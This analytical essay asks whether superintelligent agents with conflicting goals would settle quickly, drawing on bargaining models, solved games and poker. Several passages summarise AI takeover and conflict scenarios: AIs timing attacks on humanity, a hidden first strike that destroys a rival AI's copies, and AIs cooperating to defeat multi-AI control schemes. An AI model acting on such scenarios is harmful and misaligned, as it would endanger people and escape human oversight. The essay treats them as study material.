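# Would superintelligent agents with conflicting goals settle their conflicts quickly?

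## What exactly is claimed, and what does it assume?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including prediction, planning and negotiation. People who study the long-term future of artificial intelligence sometimes ask what would happen if two or more such agents wanted incompatible things. The agents might be AI systems built by rival companies or states or, more speculatively, AIs from different civilisations that meet in space. The answer affects how much destruction to expect from such a conflict, and whether bystanders should expect a long war, a short one or none.

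One common answer is that they would fight briefly or not at all. War is destructive, and agents this good at prediction should be able to work out how a war would end. They could then agree to that outcome without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. *What is a "value handshake"?*, a short explainer on trade between superintelligences, says that two AIs with incompatible goals might divide the universe according to their military strength or chance of victory, since they "likely know the outcome before any attack even happens". The essayist Scott Alexander imagined an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. In the passage quoted in *Values handshakes*, he points out that the loser might be wiped out, that weapons use up material that could have become paperclips, and that even the winner might end up weak enough for a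 third party to destroy it.

This is a good argument for something, but at least four different claims are mixed up in it:

- The result of the contest follows from facts that hold before it starts, such as who has more weapons.
- Both sides know that result.
- Because they know it, they settle without fighting.
- Whatever happens, it is over quickly.

Each claim in this list can be true while the next one is false, but it is easy to accept the first and then assume the rest.

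### Two agents and one reserve

Suppose agents A and B both want a reserve that holds 100 units of energy. A fight would use up 10 units of each agent's own stored energy, and A has so many more weapons that it would certainly win.

The result is already fixed, but B may not know it. If A has hidden its best weapons, B might reasonably think its chances are even and refuse to give up the reserve. It then takes a fight for B to learn that it would lose.

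Now suppose A reveals everything, so that both know A would win. If A takes 95 units and leaves B with 5, A does better than the 90 it would net from fighting, and B does better than losing 10 for nothing. But B may still choose to fight a war it knows it will lose if it has other possessions and a fight over the reserve would leave A too worn down to go after them. If B hands the reserve over peacefully, A's army stays intact and can take everything else next, whatever A promised.

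Suppose instead that B can rely on A's promises. They settle without fighting, but they could still spend twenty years haggling over whether B keeps 1 unit or 9, inspecting each other's stores, or moving the energy from one place to another.

The claim that the agents would settle their conflicts quickly doesn't depend on any of the other claims. For example, agent A could destroy agent B in a second, before B knew there was a contest.

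Agents can also settle when luck would affect who wins a fight, if both know the odds. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7. The standard tool for comparing the agents' options is expected utility, which multiplies the value an agent places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. If each agent values only the number of units of energy it ends up with, fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. A 70–30 split without a fight gives each of them 10 more.

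"Knowing the outcome" can mean knowing the odds or knowing who will win. If both sides know the odds are 70–30 in A's favor, B can hope for about 30 units. If both sides know that A will win, a split by chance of victory gives B nothing, and B can keep at most the 10 units that A saves by not fighting. *What is a "value handshake"?* does not distinguish between these cases. An agent that could foresee the exact result of every war would have reason to offer a weaker rival much less than the phrase "splitting the universe" suggests.

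### What the agents want and what they know

Two parties have something to negotiate about only if they both prefer some outcomes to others. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, they never do, because whatever one player gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive conflict, the parties want different outcomes, but there are some outcomes that both want to avoid. A and B's conflict is only just mixed-motive, because every unit A gets from a division is one that B doesn't get, and their only shared interest is to avoid wasting 20 units on a fight.

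Political scientists use much the same set-up for states. The lecture notes *Rationalist theories of war* put one capital at 0 on a line and the other at 1, with a border at some point *x* between them, so that one state holds *x* of the territory and the other holds 1 − *x*. War destroys lives and property, and it also pulls people and resources out of civilian use. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, have a general term for ending up in such a war. They define "costly conflict" as a result that is worse for every agent involved than some other possible outcome, and ask why intelligent, rational agents would ever land there. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can.)

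Superintelligences with opposed goals need not be in a zero-sum game, even if each wants the universe for itself. *Gains from trade through compromise* describes a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate ecosystems full of suffering. Whoever controls the first AGI gets to impose its values on the future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each.

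If those are the only two possible outcomes, the sides have nothing to discuss. Their values for each outcome add up to 100, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one (subtracting 50 from every value makes them add up to 0). But there could be a third outcome, such as a world that keeps some ecosystems and changes the most painful ones. If both sides rated it at 60, they would both prefer it to a race, even though their goals would be as opposed as before.

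A simple check is whether both agents would prefer a coin flip for the universe to mutual destruction. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI would, because neither objects to the other's product. Each wants the raw material, and a 50% chance of getting it is better than none. By contrast, if one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible, every paperclip is a gain to one and an equal loss to the other. Such pairs seem unlikely to arise by accident, which somewhat supports those who expect deals.

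The remaining terms describe what the agents know. With perfect information, every player sees all the moves made so far, as in chess. With complete information, every player knows the rules and all the players' strengths and payoffs, and knows that the others know them. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because players know the rules and what everyone wants but can't see each other's cards. A and B might have perfect but incomplete information, if satellites show them every troop movement but neither knows how much pain the other is willing to bear. Each side's willingness would then be private information, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published the essay by Clifton and colleagues, describes as information about an agent's willingness or ability to fight that leaves other agents uncertain.

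Both sides need to know the same things and also have common knowledge of them, which means that both know the odds, both know that both know them, and so on. Suppose A and B have each counted A's weapons and worked out the 70–30 odds, but A doesn't realise that B has done so. A may then expect B to demand half the reserve, and may start preparing for a war that B has no intention of risking.

Even common knowledge doesn't guarantee a good result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose A and B each expect the other to attack. A gets 60 by fighting back and nothing by standing down, while B gets 20 by fighting back and nothing by standing down. So "both attack" is an equilibrium, although both would prefer the 70–30 split. To reach that split, they have to change strategies together, and the claim that rational agents will settle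 assumes, among other things, that they can always do this.

### An argument from 2017

The two extreme positions came up in a June 2017 debate over *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post about trust on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. According to the post, an AI dealing with another AI faces the same difficulty as an AI building its own successor, because neither can fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself.

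One commenter concluded that "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other." An agent can send its source code as proof of its goals, but it could have faked the code, and the more advanced the agents are, the harder it is for either to prove anything. Destroying the other side is then the safe choice. The commenter allowed only one exception, two copies of the same program, and even those might cheat.

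According to the reply, war wastes resources and happens only because two agents disagree about how it would go, so at least one of them is wrong. "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war." Instead, they will agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. Even if emails can be faked, on this view, superintelligences will find another way to reach a deal that benefits both.

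How much this shows depends on what "sufficiently rational" means. Later in the thread, it meant "closer to the mathematical ideal of rationality than to humans" and included the ability to precommit, or bind oneself in advance. On this view, agents that fail to achieve their mutual interest shouldn't count as rational. That is a fair way to use the term, but it makes the claim nearly true by definition and leaves open whether any real superintelligence would meet the standard. Another commenter raised this worry, citing the political scientist James Fearon, who traces wars between rational states to private information and to promises that neither side can enforce. The commenter was unsure whether superintelligence brings the ability to make binding commitments, and also doubted that a superintelligence has to be a single unified agent. If the part that chooses war can keep the gains and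 push the losses onto other parts, it may choose war even when the whole loses.

There was also a dispute about shared beliefs. Agents that start from different prior probabilities can look at the same evidence and still disagree about who would win. The optimistic side answered that two such agents can always be redescribed as sharing a prior. For example, an agent that gives heads a 90% chance behaves just like one that gives it 50% but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails. This doesn't seem to help much with war, because redescribing an agent doesn't change its choices, including the choice to reject an offer that it considers worse than fighting.

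The thread is least clear about speed. One claim is that a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser "will instantly merge" into a new AI with a combined goal. But in the proposed procedure for such a merger, the two sides bargain over a design, build the new AI under joint observation and then "gradually transfer all resources" to it. Elsewhere the AIs "eventually" agree on all questions of fact. The side that expected no war also conceded that "bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem" and that almost nothing is known about it. All of this is consistent with the claim that the AIs would settle, but the thread contains no real argument that they would settle quickly.

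The participants also disagreed about what would count as a war. The pessimist meant an attempt to turn the other agent off, while someone else thought "competition" was the better word for most of what they were discussing. This matters because threats play a large part in the peaceful scenario. If the paperclip maximiser has a button that could destroy half of what the other AI values, the AI they merge into will make more paperclips. The pessimist replied that this rewards building such buttons and so invites an arms race. The answer was that the AIs would foresee the arms race too, account for it in the bargain and skip it. That works if they meet before either has started building and can verify what each could have built.

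Larger groups raise the same issue. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on several systems keeping each other in check. But if twenty superintelligences could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it would be rash for a human to count on betrayal, since they are much better than the human at finding ways to cooperate. This is a strong argument against relying on their rivalry, but it doesn't prove that they would cooperate, because some possible set of twenty surely contains one that would defect.

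### Two pictures of war

Other writers expect violence, though not all expect the same kind. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) divides AI futures into "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete.

In the bleakest kind of polytheism, AIs fight to the death. Every AI wants the whole world for its own purpose, new AIs keep arriving, and even an updated version of the same system is an enemy if the update changed its goal. Each AI must then decide when to attack. For example, say an AI's chance of overpowering humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of equally matched AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. If the AI must also beat all the others, its overall chance after four years is about 16% divided by 5, or roughly 3%, so it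 does better to wait. If the two growth rates are swapped, that chance drops to about 0.3%, so the AI should attack at once, even with only a 1% chance of winning. On these assumptions, slow-growing AIs attack first and mostly fail, so the result is a messy series of fights rather than a quick resolution.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time will come into conflict with other AIs, humans and states, and that there will be "clear winners and losers". They conclude that unbounded goals require fighting, even when the goals are benevolent. That doesn't follow, since the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have unbounded goals and would still gain from a deal. Turchin and Denkenberger say themselves that an AI might build weapons to improve its bargaining position. But they are right that a lot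 depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. They calculate that if a thousand teams reached self-improving AI at random times over a year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours, though they add that most existing teams work on narrower systems. It is disputed whether that eight-hour lead would become unbeatable or disappear. They also don't assume that the fighting would be short, because an AI that puts off its real aims until it has secured the universe might fight until the end of the universe "with no resolution".

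The other possibility is a fast, silent war. In an essay on war between AGIs, A. Nobody argues that the best attack is one that the victim never sees coming. The attacker hides, maps its rival's hardware, networks and backups, and then destroys all of them in one strike that could take seconds, leaving a single winner. Humans notice only that an advanced AI system has failed for no apparent reason. A. Nobody therefore agrees with the optimists that the contest would end quickly, but disagrees with them about nearly everything else. In this scenario, the attack works because the loser doesn't foresee the result.

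However, the estimate of seconds covers only the strike. In the same essay, the attacker may first wait until it has located every copy of its rival, and there is no limit on how long that could take. A. Nobody also concedes that some copies might survive, in which case the conflict would be long, because the winner would have to suppress and monitor them until it prevailed "over time".

A. Nobody argues that cooperation would fail because, even if 99% of AGIs preferred it, a single rogue that preferred to destroy the others would force all of them to strike first. The rogue's existence alone wouldn't force this, because an AGI could join its cooperative peers in defending against the rogue, and attacking them would lose it those allies. Striking first makes sense if the AGIs can't tell the rogue from the rest and if the first strike usually wins.

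## What do solved games show about perfect play?

In a game like chess, the result of perfect play follows from the rules alone, as mathematicians have known for over a century. People who expect superintelligences to settle quickly often compare them to two perfect chess players, who they think would see from the starting position how the game must end and skip playing it. The comparison is partly right, but a game with a fixed result can still go on for a very long time, and many contests work quite differently from chess.

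Perfect play means choosing, in every position, a move that secures the best result the player can guarantee from there. It doesn't require finishing quickly or setting traps for a weaker opponent.

### Zermelo's theorem

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the basic result in 1913. It covers two-player games with finitely many positions in which the players take turns, both see every move, nothing depends on chance and one player's win is the other's loss. In any such game, either one player can force a win, meaning they can win whatever the opponent does, or both can force at least a draw.

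If every game has to end after finitely many moves, there is a simple proof by backward induction, which means working out the last positions first and using them to work out the earlier ones. Nim is a good game to try it on. Players take turns removing stones from piles, as many as they like but only from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Here is the full analysis for two piles of two stones:

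| Piles | Options for the player to move | Result for that player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | None, because the opponent has just taken the last stone | Loss |
| 1 and 0 | Take the stone | Win |
| 2 and 0 | Take both stones | Win |
| 1 and 1 | Leave 1 and 0, from which the opponent wins | Loss |
| 2 and 1 | Take one stone from the larger pile, leaving 1 and 1 | Win |
| 2 and 2 | Leave 2 and 1 or 2 and 0, and the opponent wins from either | Loss |

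Each row depends only on the rows above it, and the last row shows that the player who moves first loses the whole game if the opponent plays perfectly.

The same procedure works for any game of this kind. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise, the player's best move is to a drawn position, so the position is a draw. The rules give the results of the final positions, and because every line of play ends, working backward from those positions eventually gives the result of the starting position.

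Nim also has a shortcut that makes all this unnecessary. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) traces it to a 1901 result by Charles Bouton. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and is winning otherwise. With two piles, the player to move is losing when the piles are equal, because the opponent can copy every move in the other pile.

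### Which games have people solved?

Solving a game means proving what happens under perfect play. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) defines three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position without a strategy for getting it. A weak solution adds a strategy for each player that secures this result from the start. A strong solution covers every position that could come up.

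The board game Hex shows that it's possible to prove a winning strategy exists without finding it. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone on the board never hurts its owner. So if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but nobody knows what it is on large boards. Similarly, a superintelligence might prove that some plan would beat its rival without being able to find the plan. The rival would then have little reason to give in.

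Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a person to work out the best move in every position by hand, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to get four in a row. Victor Allis proved in 1988 that whoever goes first can win by starting in the centre column.

Checkers took much longer to solve. In *Checkers is solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Working backward from the end of the game, the team found the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forward from the start until the lines of play they needed reached one of those positions. This required solving 19 of the three-move openings,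 according to the University of Alberta (2007), which hosted the project and planned to solve the rest.

Othello, in which players flip each other's stones by trapping them in a line, is also a draw. The game starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa chose a set of positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would settle the whole game, and then did the same with positions that have 36 empty squares. A supercomputer used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to find the true results of those later positions. Where a prediction was wrong, Takizawa corrected it and looked for any further positions that now needed solving. The finished program never loses. It looks up its moves in a table until 36 empty squares remain, then uses Edax to calculate the rest.

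Both results are weak solutions, which need far less work than strong ones. Takizawa estimated that there are about 10⁵⁸ possible games of Othello, assuming roughly ten options at each of 58 moves. But proving that Black can at least draw only requires finding one good move for Black in each position and checking it against every reply by White. That leaves something like 10²⁹ lines of play, many of which pass through the same positions. Proving that White can at least draw requires the same process with the sides reversed.

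A weak solution doesn't cover positions that arise only after the player's own mistakes. It also doesn't have to exploit the opponent's mistakes, so a strategy that guarantees a draw may still draw against someone who blunders.

As of late 2026, nobody has solved chess. When Elon Musk predicted in September that it would be "fully solved one day", the website Chess.com replied that this would require mapping every possible game, and that there are far more games than atoms in the observable universe. *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) explains that the two sides were counting different things. There are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, but only about 4.6 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Chess.com was wrong that a solution requires mapping every game, since Takizawa solved Othello without doing so. Still, chess has almost 50 quadrillion times as many positions as Othello.

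Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*, reports that Musk also expected a superintelligence to "figure out ways to solve and compress" chess, and that humans couldn't understand them. He might be right, since Nim has a rule that gives perfect play without search, and nobody has shown that chess has no such rule. Garrido Merchán provides a little evidence against his view. A language model wrote out small neural networks for several games from the rules alone. The networks were perfect at Nim. In two chess endgames, they usually found an immediate checkmate when there was one, but succeeded less than 10% of the time in full play. The only exact version for the endgames was a table with one entry per position. However, this only shows that one method failed to find a short rule.

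Go is even further from a solution. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) covers only small boards, and 6 × 6 is still unsolved, while the standard board is 19 × 19. Superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position, changes the result of perfect play on a 4 × 7 board, according to the same paper. This seems to make the result of a war hard to calculate, because war has no rulebook and a small error about what's possible could change who wins.

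### Does a fixed result mean a short game?

Nim shows that perfect play can take a long time even when both players know who will win. Suppose there are two piles of a million stones each. Both players can see immediately that whoever moves first will lose. But if the loser takes one stone at a time, the winner has to do the same from the other pile, because any other reply leaves the piles unequal and gives up the win. The game then lasts two million moves. The loser could end it almost at once by taking a whole pile, but the winner has no way to speed it up.

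Zermelo himself was more interested in the length of a win than in who wins, as Schwalbe and Walker (1997) explain in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. His answer was that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than the game has positions. If the same position came up twice on the way to a win, the winner could have played the first time as they did the second time, and skipped everything in between. (Dénes Kőnig objected that the loser might not respond in the same way, and László Kalmár later filled this gap.)

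This limit is real, but it allows extremely long games. Seven-piece chess endgames have about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. At one move per second, a game that visited all of them would take about 13 million years.

Fortunately, it's possible to find the actual lengths, because computers have strongly solved these endgames. The results are in databases called endgame tablebases, which programmers build backward from checkmate:

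1. List every position in which one side is already in checkmate, and mark it as lost in 0.
2. Find every position from which a single move leads to one of those, and mark it as won in 1.
3. Find every position in which all of the defender's moves lead to positions that are already marked as won for the attacker. Mark it as lost, using the defence that lasts longest.
4. Keep going back in this way until there is nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

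Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the programmers have to finish the smaller tablebases first. They also need the results of every endgame a pawn promotion could lead to, including promotions to pieces weaker than a queen. revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the complete seven-piece collection takes up 18.4 terabytes.

There are two common ways to measure how far away a win is. Depth to mate is the number of moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion that leads to a simpler winning position, whichever comes first. Both assume that the winner hurries and the loser resists for as long as possible, and a "move" here is one turn by each side. These are the longest wins that researchers have found:

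| Pieces on the board | Moves to conversion | Moves to mate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 243 | 262 |
| 7 | 517 | 549 |
| 8 | 584 | Not known |

The two seven-piece records belong to different positions. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the 517-move one in 2006, and a project at Moscow State University found the mate in 549 in 2012, according to ChessBase (2022). The position that takes 517 moves to convert is mate in 545, as Rocky64 notes in *Eight-piece tablebases*. The 549-move record is slightly longer partly because White spends six moves turning a pawn into a knight before the hard part begins. Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion for this reason.

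Bourzutschky also found the eight-piece position. ChessBase discusses it as a candidate for the longest mate, but a note quoted in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* describes 584 as the number of moves needed for "checkmate or transition to a won 7-man ending", so 584 should be compared with 517. It might not be the final record, because there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions and, according to Lichess' *Op1*, a complete set of tables is "not on the horizon".

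Wins do not necessarily keep getting longer as games get more complicated. The record length used to roughly double with each extra piece, so people expected about 1,000 moves with eight, but the increase was much smaller. Bourzutschky suggests this is because a crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the game.

Even so, in each of these positions one side has a forced win from the start, and when both sides play perfectly, the winner still needs hundreds of moves to capture a first piece, despite knowing the result.

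In tournament chess, though, the losing side would usually get a draw from the 517-move position. The record ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. So limiting a contest's length may also change its result. A weaker agent that only has to survive until some deadline, such as the arrival of an ally, might be able to force a draw in a war it would otherwise eventually lose.

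Draws also show that a fixed result doesn't have to mean a quick finish. Zermelo's version of chess had no rule to stop endless play, and he counted a game that went on forever as a draw, a result as fixed as any other. If neither of two agents can ever defeat the other, a perfect forecast of their war might be that it never ends.

### When should a losing player resign?

If only the result counts and the opponent can't make a mistake, a losing player has no reason to prefer one losing move over another. Resigning now is as good as losing in 549 moves. Zermelo assumed that the loser would delay checkmate as long as possible, but this is an extra assumption about what the loser wants.

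Resigning a lost position is a mistake if there is any chance that the opponent will slip, because playing on has no downside and might save the game. The longest defence isn't always the best one, because a shorter line may be harder for the opponent to handle. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) notes that in many drawn positions, one player is a single small mistake away from losing. A program that uses only a strong solution doesn't account for this and tends to end up on the vulnerable side of such positions.

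The winner may have no reason to hurry either. Any move that keeps the win is perfect play, as long as the winner eventually makes progress. The tablebases that revoof describes find the quickest winning capture or pawn move, rather than the quickest checkmate, because this avoids trouble with the fifty-move rule.

People resign because playing on takes time and effort. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent makes a mistake big enough to save the game, *V* the value of saving it, and *c* the value of the time and effort that continuing would take. A losing player should continue if *pV* is greater than *c*. With a perfect opponent, *p* is zero, so any *c* above zero justifies resigning immediately. If the opponent is fallible and *c* is zero, resigning never makes sense. A human grandmaster who resigns a lost position usually has a very small *p* and would face hours of unpleasant work by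 playing on.

Agents A and B's contest over the reserve of 100 units of energy fits this pattern. Fighting would use up 10 units of B's energy. If A offers nothing, B should give up the reserve unless it thinks A has more than a 10% chance of losing it through a blunder. If A offers 5 units, the threshold rises to 15%. (This assumes that B cares only about energy and isn't worried about what A will do next.) So the comparison with chess supports a quick end to the contest only if we add that fighting uses up things the players want, which chess leaves out.

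### Simultaneous moves and hidden cards

Zermelo's theorem also depends on players being able to see what has happened so far. In matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't. If A always plays heads, B can win by always playing tails, and vice versa. For any pair of choices, one player would do better by switching.

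The solution is to randomise. Suppose A plays heads with probability *p*. On average, A wins 2*p* − 1 dollars if B plays heads and 1 − 2*p* if B plays tails. Unless *p* is ½, one of these is negative, and B can choose that one. If *p* is ½, A breaks even on average whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the game is worth zero to both.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, a result known as the minimax theorem. The value is a number *v* such that one player has a strategy that wins at least *v* on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that holds the first player to at most *v* on average. These strategies may have to be mixed, which means choosing between moves with fixed probabilities.

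In an example slightly more like a war, B has two depots, one with 3 units of energy and one with 1, and can guard only one of them. A can raid only one, and gets whatever is inside if B has left it unguarded. If A always raided the big depot, B would always guard it and A would get nothing. B's best strategy is to guard the big depot three quarters of the time. A then gets the same average from raiding either depot, 3 × ¼ = 0.75 units from the big one and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from the small one. A's best strategy is to raid the big depot only a quarter of the time, which secures an average of 0.75 units whichever depot B guards.

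Both agents can work all of this out in advance, and so can anyone else. But 0.75 units is only A's average gain. In any single contest, A gets nothing with probability 3/8, one unit with probability 9/16 and three units with probability 1/16. More intelligence doesn't help predict which of these will happen if B's choice depends on a physically random event. If B instead uses an ordinary computer program to generate its "random" choices and A copies the program, A can take an unguarded depot every time. So agents like these have a strong reason to make themselves unpredictable, which counts against the idea that they would foresee exactly how their contest ends.

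Poker shows the same thing with hidden cards. According to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), solving a game of this kind means getting close to an equilibrium. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta did this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even the best possible opponent would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind (a small compulsory bet) per hand from the flaws in their strategy. They also found that the dealer wins about 0.09 big blinds per hand on average when both sides play perfectly. But either player can lose up to 24 big blinds on a single hand, so the average is a poor guide to the result of any one hand.

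Perfect poker also involves bluffing. Suppose there are 2 dollars in the pot, and A draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser. Only A sees it. A can bet 2 dollars or show the card. If A bets, B can call by putting in 2 dollars or fold and give up the pot. If A bet only with winning cards, B would always fold. A should therefore bet with every winning card and half of the losing ones, so that a third of its bets are bluffs. B then does equally well by calling or folding, but should call half the time to stop A from bluffing more.

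With this strategy, a winning card is worth 3 dollars to A on average, because A collects 4 dollars when B calls and 2 when B folds. A losing card is worth nothing on average, because A wins as much from the bluffs that work as A loses on those that don't. Before drawing a card, A can therefore expect 1.50 dollars, and B can expect the other 50 cents.

As in the 70–30 war over the reserve, the agents can still settle for what they expect to get on average, as long as playing uses up resources. If the raid on the depots would use up 0.1 units of each agent's energy, A would accept anything above 0.65 units to stay at home, and B would give up to 0.85.

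Settling also works in the card game if the players do it before A draws. If a hand costs each player $0.25 to play, both would rather split the pot, with $1.50 for A and $0.50 for B, than play. But once A has seen a winning card, it expects $2.75 from playing, which is more than the whole pot, so it will turn down any split of the pot.

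## Why would rational adversaries settle instead of fighting?

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, rational states should prefer a settlement to fighting, just as two card players who have to pay for every hand would rather split the pot than play for it. Fearon's central puzzle is why states keep fighting anyway.

Adversaries can each expect to gain from fighting and still both do better by settling. In the contest over the energy reserve, A and B can expect to net 60 and 20 units from fighting, but a 70–30 split would give each of them more. So it isn't enough to say, as is common, that states fight when each expects the benefits to exceed the costs. To explain war, we also need to know what stops them from agreeing to a split like this.

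### War as a costly lottery

Fearon models war as a lottery. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, and *x* is A's share of it. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting causes A a loss of *a* and B a loss of *b*, measured in the same units as the prize.

Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A on average, so A prefers any settlement in which *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B would get 1 − *x* from a settlement and 1 − *p* − *b* on average from fighting, so B prefers to settle if *x* is less than *p* + *b*.

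The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total value the two sides would lose by fighting. As long as this is greater than zero, both sides prefer some deal to fighting, even if one of them is far stronger. For the reserve, the range covers divisions that give A between 60 and 80 units.

The war never happens, but it still determines what each side can get. Here is how the range moves when the facts about the war change:

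| The war they would have fought | Range for A's share |
| --- | --- |
| A wins with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 10 | 60 to 80 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 | 70 to 90 |
| B's cost rises to 20 | 60 to 90 |
| A's cost rises to 20 | 50 to 80 |

An agent can improve its bargaining position by building weapons it never uses, or by finding ways to make a war more damaging to its rival.

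How they bargain determines where in the range they settle. If A can make a single final demand, it does best to ask for 80 units, the most B will give up without fighting. If B makes the only offer, it needs to offer A only 60.

The settlement also depends on what each side already holds. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from an existing division and asks whether either side would fight to change it. Suppose A holds 50 units of the reserve but would get 60 by fighting. B then has to hand over 10 to keep the peace, leaving it with 40, twice what it could expect from a war. If A already holds 65 units, neither side would gain by fighting, so the division stays the same even though A is much stronger.

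Powell points out that in this model, when both sides know everything, the side facing a threat always prefers to concede enough to avoid war, however much that is, because it gets to keep what the war would have destroyed. This fits badly with the start of the Second World War. Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew surer. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell concludes that something other than ignorance can cause war, and thinks the cause is usually that one side can't trust the other to keep a deal.

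### Why would they agree at once?

Any share for A between 60 and 80 beats war for both sides, but A and B could still argue about the exact number for years. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies this kind of haggling. Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both have complete information, and both would rather have their share sooner. In the simplest version, a slice that arrives one round later is worth only *d* times as much, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

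Suppose whoever makes the offer gets a share *s* of the pie. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, so rejecting is worth *s* one round later, or *ds* now. The proposer has to offer at least *ds* and has no reason to offer more. So *s* = 1 − *ds*, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*) while the other player gets *d*/(1 + *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, the proposer offers 47.4% of the pie and keeps 52.6%. The other player could reject this and get 52.6% in the next round, but that would be worth only 47.4% now, so it may as well accept. A greedier offer would be rejected, and the original proposer would then get 47.4% a round late, worth about 42.6% now. Both players can foresee all the later haggling, so the proposer already accounts for it in the first offer.

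This derivation assumed that every proposer gets the same share. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) proves that this must be true if the players never rely on empty threats. Such an outcome is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response after every possible series of moves, including ones that never happen. The proof for players with a common discount factor starts by letting *M* be the most a proposer could get in any such equilibrium and *m* the least.

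1. The other player accepts anything above *dM*, because it can't get more than that by waiting. So the proposer can always get at least 1 − *dM*, which means *m* ≥ 1 − *dM*.
2. The other player can always get at least *dm* by waiting, so the proposer can't get more than the rest. This means *M* ≤ 1 − *dm*.
3. Putting the first inequality into the second gives *M* ≤ 1 − *d* + *d*²*M*, and so *M* ≤ 1/(1 + *d*). The first inequality then gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*). Since *m* can't be larger than *M*, both must equal 1/(1 + *d*).

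Agents that can exchange offers in a millisecond lose almost nothing by waiting a round, so their discount factor *d* is close to 1 and they split the pie almost equally, whoever makes the first offer. But a small difference in patience can make the split very unequal. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.9, A gets about 92% of the pie when it makes the first offer.

"At once" here means in the first round. The model doesn't include the time it takes to work out the right offer or hand over the pie, so it gives no reason to expect that two superintelligences would finish dividing a galaxy quickly.

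The players in this game also can't fight. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds the option of imposing a settlement by force at some loss. Such an option doesn't always change the outcome. According to an exercise in *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005), letting each player walk away has no effect if walking away is worse than the share they would get anyway. In the contest over the reserve, fighting is worth only 20 units to B, so that option is irrelevant, but A has no reason to accept 47 or 53 units when fighting is worth 60.

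Suppose that *d* is 0.9 and the side that receives an offer can fight instead of accepting. When B makes the offer, it has to give A 60 units and keeps 40. When A makes the offer, B could wait a round and keep 40, which is worth 36 now, so A offers 36 and keeps 64. The agents agree immediately, and A gets 60 or 64, depending on who goes first. If A could make a single final demand, it would get 80. Neither procedure produces the 70–30 split that some people expect, in which each side's share equals its chance of victory.

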